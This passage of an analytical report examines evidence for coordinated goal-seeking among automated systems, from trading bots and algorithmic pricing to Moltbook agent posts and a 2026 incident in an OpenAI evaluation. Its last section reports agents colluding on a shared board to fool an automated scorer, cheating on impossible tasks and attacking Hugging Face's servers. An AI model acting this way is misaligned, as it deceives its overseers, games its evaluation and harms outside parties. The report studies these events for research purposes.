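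A steady total could mean that no bots stopped, or that some did and others took over their trades. Wu favours the first explanation because a bot on Ethereum has to decide within milliseconds to win a trade, while a call to a cloud language model takes several seconds. That argument is persuasive for arbitrage. It also means that these outages cannot be used to test for compensation, since there were probably no missing bots to replace.

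The results for liquidations were harder to interpret. When the collateral for a blockchain loan loses too much value, a bot can repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral at a discount. In the main sample of 156 outages, liquidations ran at about a quarter of their rate on nearby days. In a larger sample of 198, they ran at about half, and the uncertainty range included no change. Smaller operators' share of liquidations did not detectably change, so there was no sign that large operators had taken over from small ones.

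Bots can liquidate only loans that are in trouble, and these come in bursts when prices fall. The outages may simply have coincided with calmer markets. Wu does not explain the shortfall and suggests counting liquidation opportunities separately, using the price feeds that trigger liquidations. These opportunities correspond to d in the compensation test. Without a measure of them, the low counts could reflect either idle bots or a lack of loans to liquidate.

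These outage and ban studies measure what changes when people or companies lose an AI service, and none tests for joint steering. To test for it, an investigator would need to know which deployed systems depended on the failed service while running, and when each one stopped. Subscription records are not enough, because the Ethereum operators seem to have used AI to write their bots but not to run them. The investigator would also need the actions of each system that kept running, a measure of the disturbance, and logs of manual overrides and switches to backup vendors. The investigator would have to specify the suspected target in advance, because in a large dataset some quantity will have stayed steady by chance.

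The most useful outage would disable one vendor's systems and leave another's running. If the remaining systems made up for the missing ones, the cause could not be that copies of the same program behave alike. A complete shutdown leaves no remaining systems to observe, as when Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was offline for 44 hours.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

Some interruptions are deliberate. In its complaint against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) describes a pricing program codenamed Project Nessie. According to the complaint, Amazon learned from tests in the early 2010s that competitors often matched its price increases. For each product, Nessie predicted whether the online store with the lowest price would follow an increase, and raised Amazon's price if this was likely. If the other store followed, Amazon kept the higher price. Amazon allegedly thought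 the risk of being temporarily more expensive was worth taking if other stores followed at least 20% of the time.

The FTC alleges that Amazon turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. It cites Amazon's calculations that the program earned over $1 billion in additional profit from 2016 to 2018. Amazon, however, said Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels (Insurance Journal, 2023).

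Price and cost records could help decide between these accounts. If Amazon is right, Nessie should mostly have acted on products that were selling at or near a loss, and their prices should have started to spiral downwards again whenever Amazon switched it off. The FTC alleges instead that Nessie raised prices on products that Amazon was already selling at a profit.

Even if all the allegations are true, they do not describe joint steering. The other stores' programs followed Amazon's price, as merchants' programs did when a competitor adopted a resetting rule, and Amazon exploited this predictable response for its own goal. To suspect a joint goal, an investigator would need evidence that the other programs would have abandoned the higher price once it stopped benefiting both sides.

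Switching Nessie off could still show how far other stores' prices depended on it, but Amazon's choice of dates weakens the evidence. The FTC says Amazon paused Nessie for the holiday season and for Prime Day, its annual sale, because of greater media attention and customer traffic. Stores tend to change their prices at such times anyway. Suppose a Nessie product costs $20 in October and $18 in December, when Nessie is off, while other products fall from $20 to $19. A before-and-after comparison attributes a $2 difference to Nessie, and difference-in-differences attributes $1. Even the smaller figure is correct only if both groups' prices would have fallen by the same amount in December if Nessie had stayed on. Amazon picked the Nessie products because competitors followed its prices on them, so there is little reason to assume the two groups would have had the same discounts.

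The dates when Amazon turned Nessie back on or expanded it are no better. To recover lost profit, Amazon allegedly ran the program in January 2017 on twice as many products as before the holidays. That year it also allegedly used Nessie more widely to help close a projected $450 million shortfall in operating profits. A company that is short of profit may raise prices in other ways too. The FTC links the final pause, in 2019, to regulatory scrutiny that also led Amazon to change or conceal other practices. An accidental fault on an ordinary day would avoid these problems, because neither the season nor Amazon's finances would have determined its date.

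Amazon allegedly limited the number of products under Nessie at any time and rotated them, which offers a better comparison. If the order of rotation was more or less arbitrary, researchers could compare products under Nessie with similar products not yet rotated in, in the same week and at the same stores. That would be close to an experiment, but it would require Amazon's internal schedule.

### Bans on rent-setting software

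Laws against rent-setting software interrupt its use on dates its owners did not choose. San Francisco passed the first such ban in September 2024, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against ‘Rent-Setting’ Software* (2025). Soon afterwards, RealPage announced that its recommendations in the city would no longer use competitors' nonpublic data. New York and California became the first states with bans in October 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 14 local laws.

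| Law takes effect | Places |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | San Francisco |
| February to July 2025 | Philadelphia, Providence, San Diego, Jersey City, Hoboken, Seattle |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | King County (Washington), Berkeley, Spokane, Portland (Oregon), Minneapolis, Santa Ana |
| January 2027 | Rockville (Maryland) |

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage applies across the country. Rico (2025), in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*, reports that the terms proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using current nonpublic data to recommend rents. RealPage could train its software on nonpublic data only if the data was at least a year old. The company admitted no wrongdoing and maintains that its earlier use of nonpublic data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

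The rent increases that critics cite against the bans are almost no evidence of the bans' effects. Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) reports that asking rents rose by 7.3% in a year in New York and by 16.9% in San Francisco, and that both places have banned algorithmic rent-setting. San Francisco's ban took effect in October 2024, so a yearly change reported in June 2026 compares two dates after the ban. City councils may also pass such laws because rents are already rising quickly. With no comparison city, the figures do not show whether rents would have risen faster without the bans.

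Any effect on a citywide average would probably be small. In the rental conduct test, the estimated markup from coordination was about 1.4% of the average rent, and software users managed about a third of the apartments in the data. Ending that markup would lower average rents by about 0.5%, which would be too small to notice against a rise of 16.9%.

A better study would use individual buildings. It would compare those that used the software with similar buildings in the same city that did not, and then make the same comparison in a city without a ban. Suppose that, after a ban, rents rise by 5% at buildings with the software and by 6% at the others, while in the comparison city they rise by 8% and 7%. The estimated effect is

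(5 − 6) − (8 − 7) = −2 percentage points

The first difference removes anything that affects all rents in the city with the ban, such as a surge in jobs. The second removes anything that affects software users everywhere, such as a change in demand for large modern buildings.

Because the bans start on different dates, a shock in any one month is unlikely to explain a change that appears in each city as its own ban begins. But using a city with an earlier ban as the comparison can hide a later ban's effect. Suppose Seattle's ban lowers rents by 1% in its first months, while the effect of San Francisco's earlier ban is still growing and takes another 1% off rents there. A study that compared Seattle with San Francisco would find no effect. The comparison cities should therefore be places that have no ban yet, such as Minneapolis before March 2026.

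The study should also measure occupancy. If the software helped landlords set rents as a group, a ban should lower rents and raise occupancy, especially in neighbourhoods where many landlords used the same program. Rents and occupancy should change little where only one landlord used it. If rents fell while more apartments stood empty, weak demand would be a better explanation.

The comparison cities have also been affected. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that software vendors have already changed their products in response to investigations and new laws, and that settlements restrict how several large landlords may use them. Such changes can reach buildings in cities without a ban, so the date each building stopped using competitors' data matters more than the date of the local law. Outsiders seldom know that date, although the firm advises landlords to record it for each property because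 it may determine their liability.

The date a ban takes effect can be uncertain. Shelterforce reports that Berkeley paused its ban on rent-setting software until March 2026, whereas Morgan Lewis gives January 2026 as the effective date. How many rents a ban could change is also unclear, because RealPage has testified that landlords accept about 35% of its recommendations, while former employees put the figure nearer 90%.

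Neither Shelterforce, in an account updated in February 2026, nor Morgan Lewis, writing that August, cites an estimate of how the bans affected rents. If a sound study found no effect, that could mean that the software had never coordinated rents, or that landlords had found another way to coordinate, such as by following each other's advertised rents, which most of these laws do not appear to restrict.

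Because the settlement applies nationwide, an investigator would have to compare neighbourhoods where many apartments used RealPage with neighbourhoods where few did. The settlement's terms may also help to explain how any coordination worked. If the programs kept rents high by tracking competitors' current rents, those rents should fall once the programs lose that information. If the programs had instead learned from pooled data to underestimate how many tenants a single landlord would lose by charging more, they could learn the same mistake from year-old data, and rents might stay high. Shelterforce reports that RealPage is also expected to redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, which would confound the test.

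## Posting records from a social network of AI agents

Rents and share prices show what systems did. Posts also contain agents' claims about what they want, but an agent can write about a goal without pursuing it. Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there had announced a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and claimed to be inventing a private language. Thousands of agents with different owners taking up a common cause would be joint steering on a large scale, but human operators could have produced the same posts by asking for them.

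*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents take part in Moltbook. The owner runs OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. OpenClaw wakes the agent at regular intervals (the "heartbeat"), and the agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server, reads recent posts and may write something. The owner also writes files that set the agent's personality, and can tell it to post at any time. Outsiders see the post and its timestamp but not any instruction from the owner.

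In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues studied 137,485 posts by 27,269 agents over nine days. They found 50 communities related to religion. One religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets and a lobster god. Only 646 posts (0.47%) were anti-human, and these were often satirical, while 13,644 were pro-human. The researchers describe the agents' institutions as spontaneous, but also ask whether these institutions reflect genuine coordination or patterns from the agents' training.

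### Who owned the agents

Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated all the agents, an average of 88 each. One person could register any number of agents with a simple loop. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed system also let people post as any agent, so some posts may not have come from an AI system.

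That ratio describes registered agents, most of which probably never posted. In Li's data for the first ten days, the 22,020 agents that wrote something belonged to 18,651 accounts on the social network X, or about 1.2 agents per account. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected data until 9 March, found 106,916 X accounts with linked agents, and only eight had more than one. One person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the accounts they found had neither a profile picture nor a description, so their conclusion that there were no bot farms is too strong. Li also found 6,823 agents in groups of three or more with nearly identical names, including 167 versions of "coalition_node". The number of people behind the posts is unknown and could be well below the number of owner accounts.

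### Labelling agents by their timing

Li tried to infer from timestamps which agents people were prompting. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at regular intervals, but its owner may ask for a post at any time. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. Four intervals of 4 hours give a coefficient of 0, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as mixed.

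The shares changed when Li extended the dataset and raised the number of posts an author needed for a label.

| | First ten days | Fourteen days |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Authors | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Minimum posts for a label | 3 | 5 |
| Authors with a label | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.9% | 54.8% |

Li did not know for certain how any of the agents were operated, so Li checked the labels against other evidence. In the ten-day data, X accounts with no followers owned 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular ones. The most irregular agents also scored about twice as high for promotional, generic or assigned-looking content. Li took the agreement between these measures and the labels as validation.

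In the larger dataset, the timing labels' association with both content and ownership almost disappeared, at 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Li then described the three signals as measuring separate aspects of behaviour. That is possible, but content and ownership no longer provided independent support for the timing labels, and Li relied on the site's shutdown to validate them instead.

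### Why an undisturbed agent can look irregular

An agent that wakes on schedule does not have to post every time. Suppose it posts with probability p at each wake-up, independently of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a variance of (1 − p)/p², so the coefficient of variation is

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half its wake-ups scores 0.71, which Li's method counts as mixed. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to score below 0.5. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a rule file under which a cautious Moltbook agent must not post whenever it is unsure that a post is necessary, accurate and safe. If that agent posted at one wake-up in ten, it would score 0.95, even if nobody intervened after writing the file.

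Posts missing from the data have the same effect as posts an agent skipped. Li's ten-day collection has a third fewer posts than the nine-day collection by Zhang and colleagues, which apparently covers nearly the same period. If a collection misses a third of posts at random, an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals scores about 0.58.

Neither effect can push the long-run coefficient above 1, but a change of schedule can. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, within Li's period, Moltbook changed the visit interval in its checklist from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every visit, for two days on each schedule, would have a coefficient of 1.24. Li's method would classify this agent as human-influenced even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

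*Autoreflection* (2026) lists other ways an agent's timing can become irregular without a human writing its posts, including replies to mentions, limits on how often an agent may contact the server, and an owner's laptop shutting down. It says that strict regularity around the clock can prove automation, but that irregularity is only weak evidence of a human author. Data from the busiest accounts support that view. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March, and 99 had irregular timing, with rapid bursts of activity separated by long pauses. One of them performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person to type.

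The method can also misclassify agents prompted by humans as autonomous. Suppose an agent posts only when its owner asks, and the owner asks at random times. After three posts there are two intervals, a and b, and the agent's coefficient is |a − b|/(a + b), which is below 0.5 half the time (or about a third of the time with the other common formula for the standard deviation). Li's first version would therefore have classified many such agents as autonomous. Requiring five posts reduces this error, which may be one reason why the autonomous share fell.

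### The shutdown and the reset of access tokens

After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's access token, the secret code its software needs to use the site. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all labeled authors. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

The dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li's methods section puts it between 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours, not the 44 the paper reports. The introduction says the site went offline on 1 February, and a start at 17:35 that day would make the gap almost exactly 44 hours. But some activity is dated 2 February, which falls within the shutdown on either dating. Li's data include 101 comments from that day by four accounts, Zerhoudi and colleagues show a spike in activity that day, and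 *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites a post with that date. Either the site was only partly offline or some of the timestamps are wrong.

The two figures for the overall share of human-influenced authors, 36.9% and 54.8%, are easier to explain. They come from the ten-day and fourteen-day datasets, which also had different minimum numbers of posts. The share of irregular authors among early returners, 87.7%, is 51 percentage points above the first figure and would be only 33 above the second, but the 87.7% would need recalculating too. There is no single baseline in any case, since the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% after it when Li moved a shorter time window through the data.

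Li's explanations of the reset are harder to reconcile. The paper says that every agent had to re-authenticate, and that regular agents came back later because their owners first had to notice the outage. It also says that the reset disrupted human prompting, and suggests that whatever survived could spread through autonomous agents alone. But if every token had changed, an autonomous agent also needed a person's help to return. An early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but the owner may have entered the new token and then left the agent to run by itself.

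The outage also left a long gap in the record of any agent that posted both before and after it. If an agent has k intervals of h hours and one gap of g hours, its coefficient is

√k × (g − h) / (kh + g)

An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after it, would have 18 four-hour intervals and one 44-hour interval, giving a coefficient of variation of 1.46. The coefficient is above 1 for any agent on this schedule with between 2 and 76 four-hour intervals, and fourteen days that include the outage can contain at most 73. Li excluded intervals shorter than a second but describes no correction for the outage.

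An agent could therefore look human-operated because it posted before the shutdown and returned soon afterwards. Early returners would include many such agents, while the wider population also included agents that posted only before the shutdown or only after it. Comparing early returners with everyone else cannot validate the labels until someone repeats the comparison with the shutdown gap removed.

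### Where the viral themes began

Li searched for the earliest post on each of six themes and looked up its author's timing label. The first authors to write about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency had coefficients above 1. The first author of an anti-human post had a coefficient of 0.88, in the mixed range. The first to write about "my human" and about a secret language had posted too rarely for a label. Li concludes that people, not autonomous agents, were behind most of the content that made headlines.

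Four authors with labels are too few to support that. In the ten-day data, 26.5% of labelled authors counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous authors 29% of the time. With the fourteen-day share of 15.3%, that would happen 51% of the time. The search terms were also broad, including "existence" for consciousness and "humans are" for hostility, so the earliest match for a topic may not be where that topic began.

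Li's other evidence is the change after the restart, when anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.14% of all posts. Li attributes this fall to the effort that human operators needed to reconnect. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that human-operated agents returned first, because those agents' posts should then have become more common. The two claims could both be true if the first people back were promoters and the writers of manifestos had lost interest, and the share of promotional posts did rise, from 20.1% to 28.0%. But posts about "my human" also fell by more than half, and Li attributes those to Moltbook's suggested topics, so a fall after the restart does not show whether a person had been prompting the posts.

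The paper also uses features such as length to estimate that human influence halves every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies. Average length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 words two replies down in threads started by human-influenced authors, and from 113 to 22 in threads started by autonomous authors. Because replies are shorter than opening posts in both groups, the estimate is weak evidence of how far an owner's goal spreads.

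Evidence of human involvement is better in particular cases. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined several widely shared screenshots that had fuelled headlines about AI consciousness, and found that they could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. These findings do not show what share of the thousands of other posts was made at a person's request.

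### Four accounts that wrote a third of the comments

Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32.4%) in Li's ten-day data. Almost all of their comments with a usable timestamp came on 5 February. They mostly commented on posts with few upvotes, and their comments came about 12 minutes after publication on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other comments. On 877 posts, at least two of the four commented, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

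Li concludes that one person ran all four. The short gaps alone do not prove this, because separate programs watching the same list of new posts would also respond close together. Zhang and colleagues measured a median response time of 16 seconds across the site. The volume of comments and their concentration on a single day are stronger evidence. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook introduced a daily limit of 100 comments on 31 January, yet these accounts averaged almost 30,000 each on 5 February. Four unconnected owners are unlikely to have bypassed the limit on the same day.

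If Li is right, the accounts did coordinate, but in pursuit of their operator's goal. A person who wanted visibility could have written one script that commented from four accounts early enough to appear near the top of new posts. If Moltbook then started to rank comments by quality, the script would keep posting early until its owner rewrote it. An analyst who counted the accounts as four independent agents would mistake the script's activity for that of a coalition.

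Other campaigns may have worked similarly. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents, found that 98.33% of the coordination episodes it identified lasted less than a day. People who run a promotion and then stop would be expected to produce brief episodes, but agents responding to the same passing topic could also produce them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed Moltbook's checks to run large spam campaigns and to plant hidden instructions for agents in posts.

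### Instructions that leave no trace in the timing

Even a perfect timing test would show only whether somebody triggered a post, not who chose the goal. *When Agents Talk* describes persona files in which the owner sets an agent's beliefs, topics and rules for engagement. Suppose 500 owners each write that their agent should recruit members for the Church of Molt. The agents could post every four hours for weeks without another human instruction, and might adapt their arguments to each reader. Li's method would classify them as autonomous, but their common goal would have come from their owners, who might all have been influenced by the same joke.

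Researchers disagree about how closely agents follow these files. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data and towards content that attracted upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their public profile. However, an agent could ignore its public profile and still follow its private persona file. If agents do ignore their personas, shared training is a more likely explanation for common themes than their owners' wishes.

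Moltbook also gave instructions to all agents at once through the checklist and rule files on its server. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of these files and treated the changes as natural experiments.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
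| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzles for agents that post, and looser rules on following others | Posts per day rose by 160% |
| Around 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post merely because time had passed | Posts per day fell by 48% |

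Moltbook's files apparently allowed a single company to change the behaviour of thousands of separately owned agents overnight. Someone who had the posts but not the files might have mistaken such a change for a collective decision. The files play the same kind of role as a fuel brand's headquarters in the German petrol study, except that outsiders can read most of the instructions.

The size of each effect is less certain because every agent could download the same files, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Limits enforced by the server reduce activity whatever the agents try to do, so the fall in new agents' actions is weak evidence of how agents respond to instructions. Posts fell in March from 33,868 a day to 17,616, but this followed an unusual surge from 12,176 a day in the week before 25 February.

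Of the outcomes in these data, cryptocurrency posts come closest to one that recovers after a disturbance. They made up 15.1% of the main community's posts in the week before 25 February and 53.1% in the week after. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that promoters got past the new puzzles or took advantage of the looser rules. The rebound is weak evidence that the agents were restoring a shared target after a restriction, because the rules had changed again at the same time and many of these posts were standard commands to create tokens. People hoping to profit from the tokens could have produced the rebound without the agents sharing any goal.

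### Few two-way exchanges

Several teams argue from the pattern of comments on Moltbook that it had little real social life. *Agents in the Wild* reports that 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal, meaning that both agents had responded to each other, and that 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Li found reciprocity of 1.09%. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3%, and cite earlier studies that report 22% on Twitter and 30–60% in other human communities.

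These figures are low compared with those of a society, but not compared with those of a random network. Li's network contains 68,207 links among 22,620 agents, or 0.0133% of all possible links. If the links were random, about the same share of them would be reciprocal, so the observed rate is roughly 80 times higher than chance. Some of that excess can occur without relationships between agents, because very active agents both write many posts and comment on many posts by others.

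Low reciprocity would also be weak evidence against a common goal. The number-guessing agents in Riedl's experiment worked towards a common target without exchanging messages. Agents on Moltbook could similarly respond to the same feed without replying to each other. Until March, the site's checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts, so an agent that never answered may just have been following its routine.

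The content of comments is more relevant, since agents that steer an outcome together must react to something about it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model trained on human debates to classify how comments related to earlier messages. The model labeled 64.6% of cases as having no argumentative connection and only 0.01% as disagreement. It may miss connections that human debaters would not make. Still, most comments show little sign that the agents notice and correct deviations as a group.

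### Studies that defend collective behaviour

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach a more favourable conclusion from a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on norms specific to each community and enforced those norms on others. The finding about norms seems to conflict with Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found that 92.5% of the communities with enough posts to analyse covered nearly every topic. Both could be right if the norms concern the form of a post rather than its subject.

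Enforcement of a norm is better evidence of joint steering than shared opinion is, because it shows agents responding to a deviation. Yet each agent might correct others for its own reasons, such as a habit from training or a line in its persona file. A stronger test would follow a community in which the most active enforcers stopped posting, as most agents on Moltbook eventually did. If the remaining agents then corrected more deviations than before, and the norm held, they would be compensating for the missing enforcers. An investigator would still have to check that the agents' owners had not asked them to do this.

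*Autoreflection* makes its case for individual agents rather than the whole network. It examines three early accounts that reasoned accurately about their own software and about Moltbook, and argues that no human could have kept up their activity. This is reasonable evidence that programs wrote the posts. It does not show where the programs' aims came from, and three selected accounts cannot represent the thousands of others.

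Another measure is the success rate on cooperative tasks, which *Governance by Design* (2026) reports as 6.7%, citing a study by Yee and Sharma. The paper treats this as detectable coordination but not as a robust ability to cooperate, and proposes its own threshold of 25% for coordination that could support institutions. A low success rate does not rule out a shared goal, since a group can pursue a goal and usually fail.

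Most of these disagreements are hard to resolve because few researchers know what the owners did. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no human users were in the interaction loop. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days and 175,036 agents, acknowledges that its data cannot separate autonomous agents from those that people direct or operate. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that the accounts it studied were non-human. To remove human operators as a confounder, an investigator would need the persona files, every message from owner to agent, and a record of which program made each post.

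*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that Moltbook's agents showed so little coordination because they had no common task. It contrasts them with agents in another 2026 incident, which coordinated without an operator's instruction when they faced a hard task, a constraint and a stake in the result. The lack of a common task could explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in their software, owners and what they were able to do.

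## Message logs and transcripts from the Hugging Face incident

Researchers who study Moltbook can read the posts but seldom know what owners told their agents to do. Investigators had much fuller records of an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran all the agents and kept transcripts, so outside investigators could read the messages the agents sent each other and the reasoning each agent wrote down before it acted.

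The evaluation used ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the programs could not be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a software repository they all used, and began to leave messages there. This improvised message board became the main channel for the attack.

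### Three people and 1.2 million entries

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period and agreed on seven questions with them. It could also remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

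The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Counting entries would have overstated how much the agents communicated, because most entries were pieces of files that agents had split up to post. Reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages, and a few thousand items that they could not classify, or roughly one item for every 17 entries.

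Three people could not read all this in six days, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the incident.

The choice of transcripts also mattered. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way will almost always make attacking look normal, because the search picks out agents that attacked. This set also contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board between 7 and 13 July. Some of these transcripts were already in the first set, and most of the published analysis uses the two sets combined.

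### Evidence of a shared aim

About 1,200 agents used the board from the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The amount of communication is weak evidence of a common goal, but the agents' choice of work is better evidence.

Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included this scorer, but hundreds of agents with many different tasks then divided up the work of fooling it.

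One agent did much of the organising. It had the same task as the agent that founded the board and received the founder's notes, but it had a larger budget (the amount of work an agent may do before its run ends). It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work traceable to it. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%.

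This agent therefore influenced many others, but it did not control the group, because most assignments came from elsewhere. The board thus differs from the four Moltbook accounts that one person probably ran. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw, so its instructions do not explain why they worked together to cheat.

Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for what they called the "collective". The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that could end their runs or make their tasks impossible. Several volunteers crashed or ended their runs early. Other experiments returned information only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so the agent could not use it.

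The agents also changed their work when a better opportunity appeared, as the definition of joint steering requires. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the result and posted it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Most had been working on other ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped Hugging Face had information about how the scorer worked.

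The figure of over 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have joined the attack only briefly. About 58% of all the agents that used the board took part. Agents uninterested in joint projects may have left before the four hours were up, which would make the higher figure less representative of the whole group.

A smaller episode comes close to the compensation test. One team depended on a shared file that only its owner, a single agent, was supposed to write. The file disappeared and the owner stopped responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The transcript shows that the teammate took over the owner's work because it was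 not getting done. This is good evidence of joint steering within one team, though a single episode cannot show how often such teams would compensate.

### Each agent's own interest

Each agent may have cooperated only to pass its own task. Agents with impossible tasks all faced the same obstacle, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them.

Sacrifices seem to count against this explanation, but how strongly depends on what the agent had to lose. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of passing its task. An experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the group would gain three passes and lose 0.4. An agent that wanted the most passes for the group would agree to the experiment, while one that wanted only its own pass would refuse. If the agent had no chance of passing, it would lose nothing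 by agreeing, so its choice would be weak evidence of its aim.

Many volunteers were close to that second position. They had already seen their flags improperly and expected the scorer to disqualify them, which recruiters used as an argument for volunteering. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run for the team's benefit, but agreed after reasoning that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero".

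Another agent had proposed a risky experiment to the board, and other agents tried it. When its own turn came, it estimated that the result was probably not worth the risk to its task, and it removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. This agent, at least, put its own score ahead of the group's need for information.

Everyday help is harder to explain by self-interest. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and that some passed on their knowledge as their runs were ending. Explicit trades, in which one agent helped another in return for the same favour, were rare. They also saw no sign of free-riding, in which an agent would use the others' results while working only on its own problem. But posting a discovery took an agent little effort, and agents preferred work that would also help with their own tasks.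 A small fraction kept working mainly on their own tasks.

The records therefore fit a mixture of aims better than either extreme. An investigator could separate these aims by checking whether agents that still expected to pass accepted experiments that would ruin their chances as often as disqualified agents did. If the rates were equal, the agents' own scores probably had little effect on their choices. The transcripts may contain enough cases, though somebody would have to judge from each agent's reasoning whether it still expected to pass.

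### One model trained to collaborate

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model behave alike without any contact, and they may also communicate unusually easily. The investigators often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because sender and reader were similar systems with similar tasks.

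The board's history includes several cases of independent invention. Its founder did not know that other agents had started a different message board some hours earlier. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the main board, and no one used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without seeing the first mailbox. From the board's entries alone, the use of mailboxes would look like a practice that spread from one agent to another.

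The transcripts can also show copying, because they record what an agent had read before it acted. The next morning, one agent inspected someone else's new mailbox and wrote that it would follow the same convention. Agents that found the board after 13 July also adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had developed. A shared model can explain why the agents quickly accepted a useful convention, but it does not explain how later agents came to use the earlier agents' version.

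Identical agents working alone might all have considered attacking Hugging Face, but they would not all have known that one agent had found a way in that morning. Participation rose suddenly after the news reached the board, which is strong evidence that contact between the agents mattered. The rise does not show whether the agents responded to the news for the group's sake or their own.

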